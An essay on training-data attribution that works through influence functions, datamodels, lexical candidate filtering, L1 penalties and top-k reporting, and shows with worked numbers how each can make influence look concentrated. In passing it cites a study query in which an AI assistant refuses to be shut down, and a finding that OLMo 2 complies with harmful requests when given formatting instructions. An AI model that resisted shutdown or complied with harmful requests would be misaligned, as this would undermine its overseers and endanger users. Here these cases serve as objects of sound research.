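# How candidate filtering, L1 penalties and top-k reporting make training-data influence look concentrated

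## Attribution scores and what it means for influence to be concentrated

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to a given model output. Researchers call the output under study the query, and it is usually a prompt together with its completion. An attribution method gives each document it examines an influence score, which estimates how much the query's log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the completion), or some other measure of the output, would change if that document were added to the training set or removed from it. These scores are useful for debugging models, cleaning training data and deciding who deserves credit or payment for that data.

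Much of the interest in whether influence is concentrated is practical. When a model gives an alarming answer or shows a trait that nobody intended, people want to know whether they can remove the behavior by finding and deleting a few documents responsible for it, then retraining.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found that OLMo 2, an open language model from AllenAI, sometimes complies with harmful requests when the user adds a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The model picked up this behaviour during preference training, in which developers show it pairs of answers and train it toward the one marked as better. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 pairs by how closely each matched the behaviour in the model's internal activations. When they deleted the top 30,000 and retrained the model, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 63%. The deleted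 pairs were only 8% of the set, but that is still a large number of examples.

*Small edits, large models* (2026) ranks 236 training documents by their influence on 80 queries about animal welfare. In each of five training runs with the documents in a different order, all ten of the highest-ranked were advocacy edits to Wikipedia. This shows which sort of document ranks highest, but not how much of the total influence the ten hold, and ten documents are already 4% of the 236.

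### How a document gets its score

The most direct score is the leave-one-out effect, which is the difference between the output of a model trained on everything and the output of one trained without a given document. Computing it takes one retraining per document, which *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) calls infeasible at the scale of language models. The paper also raises doubts about the score itself, which shifts with the randomness of retraining and can miss what documents do as a group. If forty documents all state the same fact, deleting any one of them may not change the output.

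The influence function is a cheap approximation to the leave-one-out effect. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into deep learning from robust statistics. Nobody deletes anything. One asks instead how the trained parameters would move if a document counted very slightly more in the training loss, and how the query would move with them. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled this up to models of 52 billion parameters with the formula

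influence(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where z is the training document, θ the trained parameters, f the query's log-probability and L the loss on z. It has three parts:

- The training gradient, ∇L(z, θ), taken with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on z pushes the parameters.
- The damped inverse curvature, (G + λI)⁻¹, corrects that push for the rest of the training set. G describes how sharply the training loss bends in each direction. The push counts for more where the parameters can move without much raising the loss on other documents, and for less where they cannot. The damping term λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible, since the loss of a large network is nearly flat in many directions.
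- The query gradient, ∇f(θ), is the direction that most raises the query's log-probability.

A document scores high when its corrected push lines up with the query gradient. It scores below zero when the push points the other way, so that training on the document makes the completion less likely. Adding a second copy of a document raises its weight by 1/N, where N is the number of training documents, and removing the document lowers its weight by 1/N. Because the approximation is linear, the predicted effects of these two changes are equal in size and opposite in sign.

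Grosse and colleagues report scores that directly measure the effect of adding one more copy of a document to the training data. A score of 1 means that the extra copy would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, multiplying its probability by e, or about 2.7. That would be a very large effect for one document.

Koh and Liang tested influence scores on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They picked the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified test image and retrained without each in turn. The predicted effects closely matched the actual ones. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions are a poor match for actual retraining in large neural networks. They test their scores against a more local target, which is how the parameters would change if one document gained weight while a penalty kept the model close to its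 current state. A score from a large language model therefore estimates the effect of slightly increasing a document's weight, and nobody has checked it by leaving out documents one at a time.

Another method avoids the calculus and pays for it in computing. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, draw a random subset of the training set, train a model on that subset alone, record its output on one chosen input, and do this many thousands of times. The share of the training set in each subset is the subsampling fraction, α. Then they fit a regression that predicts the output from inclusion:

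predicted output = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here d is the number of training examples, and x_j is 1 if the subset contained example j and 0 otherwise. This regression is a linear datamodel, and the weight w_j serves as an influence score. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained 300,000 networks at α = 0.5 and fitted a separate datamodel, with 50,000 weights, for each of the 10,000 test images. Each datamodel predicted the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for a wrong one. The predicted drop in the margin from deleting any group of training images is the sum of their weights.

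Ilyas and colleagues fit those weights under an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of their absolute values and sets many of them exactly to zero. They use it because one might expect a prediction not to depend on every training example. That is a sensible prior, but they assume it before fitting the weights.

*Datamodels* studies image classifiers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the method still takes a lot of compute because of all the retraining. *MATES* (2024), which is about choosing pretraining data, applies a smaller version of the regression step to language models. It replaces the full training run with a single training step on a batch of 16 documents, then uses an L1-penalised regression over a pool of 80,000 to separate each document's influence from that of its batch.

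### From a corpus to a published figure

Researchers take about five steps to get from a training corpus to a claim such as "a few documents account for most of this output", and at three of those steps they make a choice that can create some of the concentration.

The first design choice is the candidate pool, the set of documents that will receive a score. Computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus costs as much as pretraining itself, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars, and a naive method would incur that cost again for every query. They tried two ways to reduce it. One is a lexical filter, which keeps only documents that share words with the query. They kept the 10,000 with the highest TF-IDF score, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. The other is an unfiltered scan, which scores millions of documents chosen without regard to the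 query and computes their gradients once for dozens of queries. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise draw an unfiltered sample of 5 million sentences. Such samples keep roughly the corpus's mix of relevant and irrelevant text, which a filter deliberately changes.

The next step is scoring, with the influence function or a similar method, and choices made here also affect the shape of the result. Sindlinger and colleagues scale every gradient to unit length so that a few very large gradients do not dominate. Each score is then a cosine, which cannot exceed 1, and this limits how far the upper tail can extend. The scores also no longer add up to an amount of log-probability, so a share of their sum is harder to interpret.

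The researcher may then fit a model or threshold the scores. Researchers using influence functions often skip this step and keep the raw scores. For datamodels, this step is the regression, which includes the L1 penalty. Soft thresholding also happens here. It moves every value toward zero by a fixed amount and sets values no larger than that amount in magnitude to zero.

Sorting a list of attribution scores keeps every score, but it encourages people to think about rank rather than the size of the gaps. The first and second scores may be nearly equal or differ by a factor of fifty.

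The final step is deciding how much of the ranking to publish, usually the top ten or twenty documents because people cannot read millions. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) starts with a retrieval step and summarises influence by the mean and standard deviation over ten retrieved training examples for each test sample. A reader who sees only the ten scores cannot tell whether they make up 90% of the total or 0.01%.

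*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose an attribution strategy to suit the claim they want to make. I worry more about choices made in good faith. A team with a limited budget has to filter candidates. It adds an L1 penalty to keep the regression from overfitting, and it reports only ten documents because space is limited.

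### Shares of the total

Two figures describe how concentrated a list of scores is. The top-k share is the fraction of the total positive influence that the k highest-scoring documents hold. The top-percent share is the same fraction for a fixed percentage of the scored documents. In symbols, with the scores sorted from high to low and s⁺ standing for a score with negative values replaced by zero:

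top-k share = (s₁⁺ + … + s_k⁺) / (s₁⁺ + … + s_n⁺)

where n is the size of the candidate pool. The top-1% share is this expression with k equal to one hundredth of n.

Suppose a pool of ten documents has scores 6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1, −2 and −3. The positive scores add up to 10, so the top-1 share is 60% and the top-2 share is 80%. The top-10% share is also 60%, because a tenth of this pool is one document. The top 1% is 50,000 documents in a scan of 5 million but only 100 in a filtered pool of 10,000, so the top-1% shares reported in two papers can cover very different numbers of documents.

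Negative scores are set to zero because a document's share of the net total can exceed 100%. In the example the net total is 3.5, so the top document would hold 171% of it, and the share would grow without bound as the positive and negative scores came closer to cancelling. Clipping avoids this but can bias the result. Grosse and colleagues point out that part of the distribution may behave like a random walk, with many documents pushing the probability in random directions that largely cancel. Clipping keeps the upward half of that noise and drops the downward half, which inflates the denominator and makes the top documents look less important than they are. For a model of 22 billion parameters, they found that the top 1% of scanned sequences held between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. They call this "a very crude measure", suspect that it understates the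 concentration, and know of no good correction.

### Claims that are easy to run together

People who say that influence is concentrated may mean any of these:

- A few documents hold most of the total score.
- Only a few documents have a weight other than zero.
- Removing a few documents changes the output.

The top documents can hold a high share of the total influence even when every document matters very little. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language summary of the work by Grosse and colleagues, reports that a small fraction of the training data makes up most of the influence, but that the influence is still diffuse. Both can be true because a small fraction of millions of documents is still many documents. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a document with a score above 1, while a typical completion carries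 far more information than a score of 1 represents. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the completions they studied came from the combined contributions of many training examples.

Raw influence scores are almost never exactly zero, since nearly any document's gradient overlaps a little with nearly any query's. Large numbers of zeros appear when researchers apply a penalty or a threshold. If this leaves only 200 of 50,000 weights non-zero, those 200 necessarily hold all of the total weight. But a list can also be very top-heavy without containing any zeros. The number of non-zero weights depends on how large a penalty the researcher chose, so it is not by itself a measure of how many documents the model learned from.

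In practice, most people care about how removing documents would change the output, and the documents' share of the influence doesn't determine that. Suppose that 5,000 documents each raise the margin of the correct answer by 0.01, another 4,950 each lower it by 0.01, and the correct answer leads by 0.5. If the effects are additive, deleting any 51 of the helpful documents would lower the margin to −0.01 and flip the answer. Those 51 documents hold only about 1% of the positive influence, and every document's effect is the same size. Suppose instead that five documents hold 60% of a positive total of 0.4, and the correct answer leads by 3. Deleting all five would still leave a lead of 2.76.

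The first of those cases occurs in real studies. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) examined published results in economics and found several that reverse when less than 1% of the sample is dropped. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, a single observation out of 16,500 determined the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. They show that this fragility can occur without gross outliers or errors in the statistical model. It arises when the effect is small relative to the noise in the data.

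*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual shortcut for finding which documents to remove. Researchers estimate the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up the single-example effects, and they find the most damaging set of a given size by taking the examples with the largest effects. Both steps assume additivity. That assumption fails with forty copies of one fact, since each copy has a tiny effect alone but the forty together may have a large one. Ilyas and colleagues use the shortcut only to propose a candidate for an input's data support, the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes the model misclassify that input. Trying every subset is infeasible, so they remove the examples with the largest datamodel weights, then retrain several times to check whether the model now gets the input wrong.

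## How scoring only retrieved documents changes an influence share

When researchers use a lexical filter to choose documents for an influence function, word overlap determines which documents are scored. Each influence share they compute is then a share of the scored documents' total influence rather than the whole training set's. The size of the distortion depends on the combined influence of the documents the filter discards.

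### What word overlap measures

Grosse and colleagues filter with a variant of BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents by the words they have in common with a query:

score(Q, D) = Σ_t [(k₁ + 1) · e(t, D) / (k₁ + e(t, D))] · IDF(t)

The sum runs over the tokens of the query Q (a token is a word or a piece of one), and e(t, D) is 1 if token t occurs anywhere in the candidate document D and 0 if it does not. The constant k₁ is 1.5. IDF stands for inverse document frequency, and it gives each token a weight that rises with its rarity:

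IDF(t) = log((C − n_t + 0.5) / (n_t + 0.5) + 1) = log((C + 1) / (n_t + 0.5))

Here C is the number of documents in the corpus and n_t is the number that contain t. (The paper defines the sum as running over the tokens of D. Read that way, e would always be 1 and the query would drop out of the formula, so the sum has to run over the query, which also fits the paper's description in words.)

Since e is always 0 or 1, the bracket is either 0 or (k₁ + 1)/(k₁ + 1) = 1. The constant k₁ therefore has no effect, and the score is the sum of the rarity weights of the query tokens that the document contains.

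Ordinary BM25 also counts how often each token occurs and corrects for document length. With k₁ at 1.5 and a document of average length, a token gets 40% of its rarity weight for one occurrence and 87% for ten. Neither version depends on word order, but Grosse and colleagues found that influence falls to almost nothing when the phrases related to the completion come before the phrases related to the prompt. A document with the right words in the wrong order therefore passes the filter easily but has very little influence.

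Leaving relevant documents out of the pool is a worse error for anyone measuring concentration than letting irrelevant ones in. Suppose a corpus holds 10 million documents and the query is "the doctor purchased a car". If "the" occurs in 95% of documents, "a" in 90%, "car" in 4%, "doctor" in 2% and "purchased" in 1%, their rarity weights are about 0.05, 0.11, 3.22, 3.91 and 4.61. A document with all five words scores 11.9, while a document that reads "the physician bought an automobile" matches only on "the" and scores 0.05. Most of the 400,000 documents that contain "car" will score about 3.4. A pool of the size that Grosse and colleagues used holds 10,000 documents, so the paraphrase will not get in.

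A lexical filter also tends to miss translations, except where names and numerals stay the same. Grosse and colleagues found the ten English sequences with the most influence on a query in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down, then translated the query into Korean and Turkish and scored the same sequences again. In their smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. The influence grew with model size, up to 52 billion parameters. A lexical filter run on the Korean query would have removed nearly all of those sequences before scoring.

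How much influence a lexical filter misses therefore depends on the model. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences for the English version of that query all shared short strings of tokens with it, so a lexical filter suits a model like that fairly well. For the largest, the top sequences resembled the query in theme but shared little vocabulary with it. If researchers use the same filter to compare concentration across model sizes, they miss more of the influence in larger models, and part of any trend they find will come from the filter. Grosse and colleagues raise a similar problem for comparisons between queries, where a difference in influential documents may come from the model or from the word matching.

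### How much a filter misses

Influential documents that BM25 misses, such as paraphrases and translations, can be too common to ignore. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) scored 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts with both BM25 and an influence function. For OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, only 28% of the 100 most influential documents were among BM25's top 1,000, and about 65% were among its top 20,000. Random selections of the same sizes would have caught 1% and 20%. BM25 therefore does much better than chance, but it still misses most of the top documents when the cutoff is small enough to save substantial money.

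Agreement between the two rankings varied widely around the average, from almost complete for some prompts to none for others.

To test pre-filtering, Anders and colleagues also mixed the 100 most influential documents for each prompt with 100 random ones and measured how well BM25 scores separated the two groups. The area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. This probably understates BM25 a little, because they pooled the scores of all 100 prompts, and BM25 scores run higher for long queries than for short ones. The 28% and 65% figures imply an area nearer 0.75 within each prompt. Influence scores separated BM25's top 100 documents from random ones with an area of 0.83. Anders and colleagues take this as support for retrieving with BM25 and then refining with influence. That seems right for a tool that shows people relevant documents, since most of what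 BM25 retrieves has above-average influence. But a share of influence also depends on the documents BM25 misses, so the weaker result from the first test is the relevant one for computing it.

These numbers only approximate the loss, for two reasons. Anders and colleagues rank by the absolute size of the influence, so their top 100 includes documents that make the output less likely. Influence scores are also noisy. When they replaced the influence function with a cruder estimate that skips the curvature correction, the overlap between the two top-100 lists fell from 11% to 1%. A better estimator than theirs might agree with BM25 more.

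In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) trained a model on sentences stating facts it had not known, then tested which methods could retrieve those sentences. BM25, which doesn't use the model, beat every attribution method they tried on real facts. But the questions and the training sentences shared much of their wording, and the model probably almost knew some of the facts beforehand, which leaves an attribution method little to detect. So they built a second dataset around invented entities, each with four different names (such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity"), and paraphrased the relations. The attribution methods were much more competitive on this dataset.

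The retrieval target in that work is a sentence that states the fact, which is close to the kind of sentence BM25 ranks highly. Influential documents need not state the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues retrained small language models on controlled splits of the data and found that the top-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property being tested. *Select or Project?* (2026) proposes a more neutral check. A paraphrase should change a model in much the same way as the original sentence, so when the paraphrase is the query, the original should rank as the most influential document. A word-overlap score passes this check only if the paraphrase keeps the original's rare words.

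### Why the top-k share can only rise

Suppose the filter does its job and every one of the k highest-scoring documents in the corpus gets into the pool. Write T for the sum of those k scores, S for the sum of all positive scores in the corpus, and S_pool for the sum of the positive scores in the pool. Then

share in the pool = T / S_pool

share in the corpus = T / S

The top k are the same documents in both cases, so T is the same. The pool is part of the corpus and no term in either sum is negative, so S_pool ≤ S. The share in the pool is therefore at least as large as the share in the corpus, and the two are equal only if every discarded document has a score of zero or below. Dividing one line by the other gives a more useful form:

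share in the corpus = share in the pool × (S_pool / S)

The correction factor is the fraction of all positive influence that the pool captured. A pool that captured a quarter of that influence inflates every top-k share fourfold.

The proof needs the discarded scores to be non-negative, which the clipping in the definition of the share ensures. If the denominator were a net total, the discarded scores might sum to less than zero, and dropping them could lower the share.

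Akyürek and colleagues faced a similar effect with ranks. Scoring all their training examples took too much compute, so they scored a small candidate set that was guaranteed to include the correct examples along with some distractors. Removing wrong examples from a ranking can only move the correct ones up, so a retrieval score on such a set is an upper limit on the score over the full data. That is good enough for comparing methods, which was their aim, but not for claiming how much of the total influence a few documents hold.

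Here is a corpus with numbers chosen to make the effect visible. It has 10 million documents:

- 100 strong documents score 0.1 each, for a total of 10.
- 9,900 middling documents score 0.002 each, for a total of 19.8.
- The other 9,990,000 score 0.00001 each, for a total of 99.9.

A perfect filter keeps the 10,000 strong and middling documents. Their scores add up to 29.8, and the top 100 account for 10 of that, or 33.6%. In the full corpus the scores add up to 129.7, so the same 100 documents account for 7.7%. Each discarded document has a ten-thousandth of the influence of a strong one, and a reader would rightly call it irrelevant, but there are so many that together they account for 77% of the total.

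### Why the top-percent share can go either way

When the cutoff is a percentage instead of a count, filtering changes the numerator as well as the denominator. The top 1% of the pool is 100 documents, and the top 1% of the corpus is 100,000. In the corpus above, those 100,000 are the 10,000 strong and middling documents plus 90,000 of the weak ones. Their influence totals 30.7, which is 23.7% of the corpus total. The top 1% of the pool holds 33.6% of the pool's total, so the filter still exaggerates concentration, but by much less than for the top 100.

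Filtering can also make influence look less concentrated than it is. Suppose that in another corpus of 10 million, 10,000 documents score 0.01 each and the rest score 0.000001 each. The filter again keeps exactly the 10,000 highest-scoring documents. They all score the same, so the top 1% of the pool holds 1% of its influence, the lowest share possible. In the full corpus, those 10,000 documents have a total score of 100 and the rest total about 10. The top 1% of the corpus includes all 10,000 and holds 91% of the influence.

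| | Pool of 10,000 | Full corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 strong documents over a weak but enormous tail: top 100 | 33.6% | 7.7% |
| Same corpus: top 1% | 33.6% | 23.7% |
| 10,000 equal documents over a negligible tail: top 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Same corpus: top 1% | 1.0% | 91.0% |

The top-100 share obeys the inequality in both corpora, but the top-1% share need not. The top 1% of the corpus contains more documents than the top 1% of the pool. The pool's share is higher when these extra documents increase the numerator by a smaller proportion than the discarded documents increase the denominator. The pool alone is not enough to tell whether this is the case, because it depends on the scores of the discarded documents, which nobody computed.

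If a paper reports that the top 1% of candidates hold a third of the influence, that share may be higher or lower than the share held by the top 1% of the full training data. If the same paper's top-100 share is wrong, it can only be too high, provided the filter kept the 100 most influential documents.

### When the filter loses some of the top documents

Judging by the figures from Anders and colleagues, retrieval often seems to miss strongly influential documents. Missing them lowers the numerator of the influence share, which works against the inflation caused by leaving unretrieved documents out of the denominator. The net effect depends on how many are missed.

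Suppose the filter catches only 28 of the 100 strong documents in the earlier corpus, and weak documents take the other 72 places. The pool's top 100 are then the 28 strong documents and 72 middling ones, which together score 2.94 out of a pool total of 22.6, or 13%. This share is still above the true 7.7%, and most of the documents on the list are now the wrong ones. If the filter catches 14 or fewer strong documents, the pool's share drops below the true one. If it catches none, the pool's top 100 hold about 1%, and the researcher concludes that influence is diffuse, although the strongest documents were never scored.

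The inequality is therefore not guaranteed to hold once the filter misses top documents. In this corpus, only a very bad filter would reverse it, because discarding 9.99 million documents shrinks the denominator so much. If the tail had negligible influence, losing even a little of the top documents' influence would reverse it.

### What happens under a power law

These two corpora are artificial, and real influence scores have a smoother distribution. Grosse and colleagues found that the extreme upper tail roughly follows a power law for most of their queries, so it's useful to work out how a filter changes a power-law tail.

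In a pure power law, the probability that a score exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a), for x at or above the minimum m

The survival exponent a must be greater than 1 for the mean to be finite, and smaller values mean a heavier tail. The share of the top fraction p follows in three steps.

1. The score h that a fraction p of documents exceed satisfies (h/m)^(−a) = p, so h = m · p^(−1/a).
2. The density is a · m^a · x^(−a−1). Multiplying it by x and integrating from h upward gives a · m^a · h^(1−a) / (a − 1), which is the influence above h per document in the corpus.
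3. Setting h = m in that expression gives the total. The ratio of the two is (h/m)^(1−a), and substituting h from step 1 gives

top-p share = p^(1 − 1/a)

The top 1% of documents account for 65.8% of the influence when a = 1.1, 21.5% when a = 1.5, and 4.6% when a = 3.

Power-law exponents follow two conventions, and confusing them gives the wrong share. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a standard account of the mathematics, derives the same share using the density exponent, which is one more than the survival exponent a. Grosse and colleagues write their distribution function in the survival form, but their rule for when the variance is infinite, and the conclusions they draw from it, match the density form. They report an exponent of 2.1 for one query. For a pure power law, this implies a top-1% share of 9% if it is a survival exponent and 66% if it is a density exponent.

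Now cut the distribution on the score itself and keep only documents above some value c. Among the survivors,

P(X > x | X > c) = (x/m)^(−a) / (c/m)^(−a) = (x/c)^(−a)

If influence follows a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the highest-influence documents also follow one, with the same exponent and a higher minimum. The share held by the top fraction p is therefore still p^(1 − 1/a). Discarding all but the top 0.1% of documents leaves the top-1% share unchanged but raises the top-100 share. With a = 1.5, the top 100 of 10 million documents hold 2.2% of the total influence, but they hold 21.5% of the influence within the top 10,000. The share rises tenfold because the top 10,000 hold a tenth of the total.

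A lexical filter selects documents by word overlap rather than by score, and overlap tracks influence only loosely. If overlap were unrelated to influence, the pool would be a random sample and the top-percent share would again stay the same, apart from sampling error. Otherwise the share can rise or fall, depending on which documents the filter favors. With a = 1.5, if a filter keeps every document in the top 0.1% by influence and one in a hundred of the others, the top 1% of the pool hold 44% of its influence, about twice the true 21.5%. If the filter instead keeps one in a hundred of the top 0.1% and one in ten of the others, the pool's figure falls to about 14%.

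The invariance under a score cut is also limited, because it depends on the scores following a power law. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* says that few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range and that several very skewed ones don't follow it at all. Usually only the tail does. In a pool cut from inside the tail, the top fraction p of documents holds a share p^(1 − 1/a) of the influence, but the share in the whole corpus also depends on how much influence the ordinary documents below the tail hold.

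### Auditing the documents that the filter discarded

The missing quantity is the total influence of the discarded documents, and a random sample can estimate it. Score the filtered pool as usual. Then draw some of the discarded documents at random, score those too, and multiply their positive total by the number discarded divided by the number drawn:

estimated S = S_pool + (number discarded / number sampled) × (sum of positive scores in the sample)

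In the corpus with 100 strong documents, the filter discards 9,990,000. A sample of 10,000 of these has a total score of 0.1, and each sampled document stands for 999, so the estimated total for the discarded documents is 99.9. Adding the pool's 29.8 gives 129.7, which makes the top-100 share 7.7%, the correct value. This takes 20,000 scores instead of 10 million.

The top-1% share is slightly harder to estimate because the corpus's top 100,000 documents are the 10,000 in the pool plus about 90,000 others, which roughly 90 sampled documents have to represent. Sorting the pool and the weighted sample together and counting down to 100,000 documents gives 23.7%, the correct share. In a real corpus, the estimate would depend on which 90 documents happened to rank highest in the sample.

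Auditing many queries takes less compute than filtering for many queries, because one random sample can serve all of them, as in an unfiltered scan, while a lexical pool has to be rebuilt and rescored for each query. However, each query gradient is as large as the model, so storing many of them takes too much memory. Grosse and colleagues compressed the query gradients, using rank-32 approximations of each matrix, with a negligible loss of accuracy. This let them hold hundreds of queries in memory during one pass over the training data.

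The audit works well in the example because all the discarded documents have the same score. Suppose the filter had missed 50 of the 100 strong documents. The discarded documents' scores would then total about 105. A sample of 10,000 has roughly a 5% chance of including any of the 50. The other 95% of the time, the estimate is 99.9, which is slightly low, and nothing in the sample shows that the filter missed strong documents. When the sample does include one, that document counts 999 times and the estimate jumps to about 200. Although the estimate is right on average over many audits, most researchers will run only one.

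Heavier tails make this worse. When the survival exponent a is 2 or less, the variance of the scores is infinite, and the error of a sample total no longer shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The largest score in a sample of n documents grows like n^(1/a). At a = 1.1, making the sample 100 times larger makes the largest score about 66 times larger, so a single document can still account for much of the total in a very large sample.

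Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated how finite samples underestimate top-1% shares, with wealth as their main example. At a tail exponent of a = 1.1, the true share is 65.8%. Samples of 10,000 gave 48.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across samples. Samples of 100 million still averaged only 60.7%. The bias is always downward and shrinks as the sample grows, so an unfiltered scan of 10 million documents will tend to look more concentrated than a scan of 1 million from the same corpus. Averaging the shares of several small scans doesn't remove the bias. Taleb and Douady recommend fitting the tail and computing the share from the fitted exponent, but they warn that these estimates also converge very slowly when a is close to 1.

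The typical sample in the audit therefore understates the discarded total, and the corrected top-k share is more likely to be too high than too low. Sampling unevenly helps, because in the data from Anders and colleagues the most influential documents were about four times as dense between BM25 ranks 1,001 and 20,000 as they were further down the ranking. An auditor can sample heavily from the documents that narrowly missed the cutoff and lightly from the rest, and weight each group separately. If half of a 10,000-document sample comes from the 90,000 nearest misses, each of those counts 18 times, and one strong document among them adds 1.8 to the estimate instead of the 100 it would add under even sampling. The other 5,000 represent 9.9 million documents, so each counts 1,980 times, and a strong paraphrase with no words in common with the query will still distort the estimate if it is among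 them.

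## Why an L1 penalty returns a few non-zero weights

A datamodel's regression covers every training example, not just a filtered pool of candidates, so the total used to compute top-k shares initially includes them all. Fitting the regression under an L1 penalty then drops small influences by setting their weights to zero.

Ilyas and colleagues choose the weights that minimize

(1/m) Σᵢ (w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ − yᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

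Here m is the number of retrained models, yᵢ is the margin of model i on the chosen image, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if example j was in model i's training set and 0 if it was not. The first term is the average squared prediction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. This λ is unrelated to the damping term in the influence function.

Besides reflecting the prior that a prediction depends on only some of the training examples, a penalty reduces overfitting. With λ at zero the regression overfits, and an unpenalized fit to 300,000 retrained models made worse predictions for new subsets than a fit to 10,000 with a well-chosen λ. The regression therefore needs a penalty to shrink the weights, but different penalties shrink them differently.

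### Solving for one weight at a time

Suppose each example enters a subset independently with probability α, and there are enough retrained models for averages to equal their expected values. Let βⱼ be the average effect of example j, defined as the mean output over subsets that contain it minus the mean output over subsets that don't.

1. Each indicator xⱼ has variance α(1−α), and the indicators are uncorrelated. Once w₀ takes its best value, the expected squared error is therefore C + α(1−α) Σⱼ (wⱼ − βⱼ)², where C is the variation that no linear function of the indicators can predict.
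2. Adding the penalty leaves a separate problem for each example, which is to minimize α(1−α)(w − β)² + λ|w|.
3. Take β > 0. For positive w the slope of this expression is 2α(1−α)(w − β) + λ, which is zero at w = β − λ/(2α(1−α)).
4. If that value is zero or negative, the expression rises for every positive w, so its minimum is at w = 0. A negative β gives the mirror image.

Together these give

wⱼ = sign(βⱼ) · max(|βⱼ| − t, 0), with t = λ/(2α(1−α))

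This is soft thresholding, with a threshold t of 2λ at α = 0.5 and about 5.6λ at α = 0.1. The same λ therefore removes more weights when the subsets are small.

An L1 penalty sets some weights to exactly zero because |w| has a kink at zero. Moving a weight from zero to a tiny value ε adds λε to the penalty and reduces the error by about 2α(1−α)|β|ε. If the increase is larger than the reduction, the best weight is exactly zero, even though the example's true effect is non-zero.

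A ridge penalty, which adds up squared weights, has no kink. A tiny weight ε adds only λε² to the penalty, which is negligible next to the reduction in error, so every example with a real effect gets a non-zero weight. Minimizing α(1−α)(w − β)² + λw² gives

wⱼ = βⱼ / (1 + λ/(α(1−α)))

Ridge shrinks every weight by the same factor. That factor cancels in a top-k share, so the shares do not change.

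The L1 penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount t, or to zero if its size is t or less. A weight of size β above t keeps the fraction 1 − t/β, which grows with β. The top k therefore keep a larger fraction of their influence than the rest do, so the top-k share can only rise or stay the same. This also holds for the top 1% of all training examples, since that is a fixed number of examples. It need not hold for the top 1% of the non-zero weights, because a larger λ makes that group smaller.

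A plain cut leaves the top-percent shares of a power-law tail unchanged, but soft thresholding also subtracts t from each survivor. The share of the survivors' weight held by their top fraction p then rises from p^(1 − 1/a) to

a · p^(1 − 1/a) − (a − 1) · p

With a = 1.5, subtracting t raises the share of the survivors' total influence held by the top 1% of them from 21.5% to 31.8%. If 50,000 training examples have effects that follow this power law, the top 50 hold 10% of the true influence. If λ is chosen so that 500 weights survive, discarding the other 49,500 examples raises the top 50's share to 46%, and subtracting t from the survivors raises it to 65%.

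### Ten strong examples and a thousand weak ones

A training set might have 1,010 examples whose effects are additive, where ten have an effect of 0.5 each and 1,000 have an effect of 0.01 each. The ten strong examples would then contribute 5 out of a total of 15, or a third of the influence.

Fitting a datamodel with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.01 gives a threshold of 0.02. The strong weights are 0.48 and the weak ones are zero, so the ten strong examples now have 100% of the weight.

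The fit still predicts the output well, explaining 96% of its variance over random subsets. An example with effect β contributes α(1−α)β² to that variance. The strong examples contribute 0.625 and the weak ones 0.025, for a total of 0.65. The fit does not explain the 0.025 from the weak examples, plus another 0.001 because it shrinks the strong weights from 0.5 to 0.48.

The weak examples hold two thirds of the influence but account for only 4% of the variance, because variance depends on squared effects. A random half of the data contains about 500 of the 1,000 weak examples, with a standard deviation of about 16, so their joint contribution is 5 with a standard deviation of 0.16. The strong examples contribute 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.79. Because the weak examples' joint contribution barely changes from one subset to the next, the regression fits it as a constant, in the intercept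 w₀.

| Penalty | Strong weight | Weak weight | Non-zero weights | Top-10 share | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1,010 | 33% | 100% |
| L1, λ = 0.001 | 0.498 | 0.008 | 1,010 | 38% | 99.8% |
| L1, λ = 0.004 | 0.492 | 0.002 | 1,010 | 71% | 97.5% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 0.48 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 96.0% |
| Ridge, λ = 0.0625 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 1,010 | 33% | 96.0% |

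The fits in the last two rows predict random subsets equally well, but one gives all of the weight to the ten strong examples and the other gives them a third, so accuracy on random subsets can't show which fit is right.

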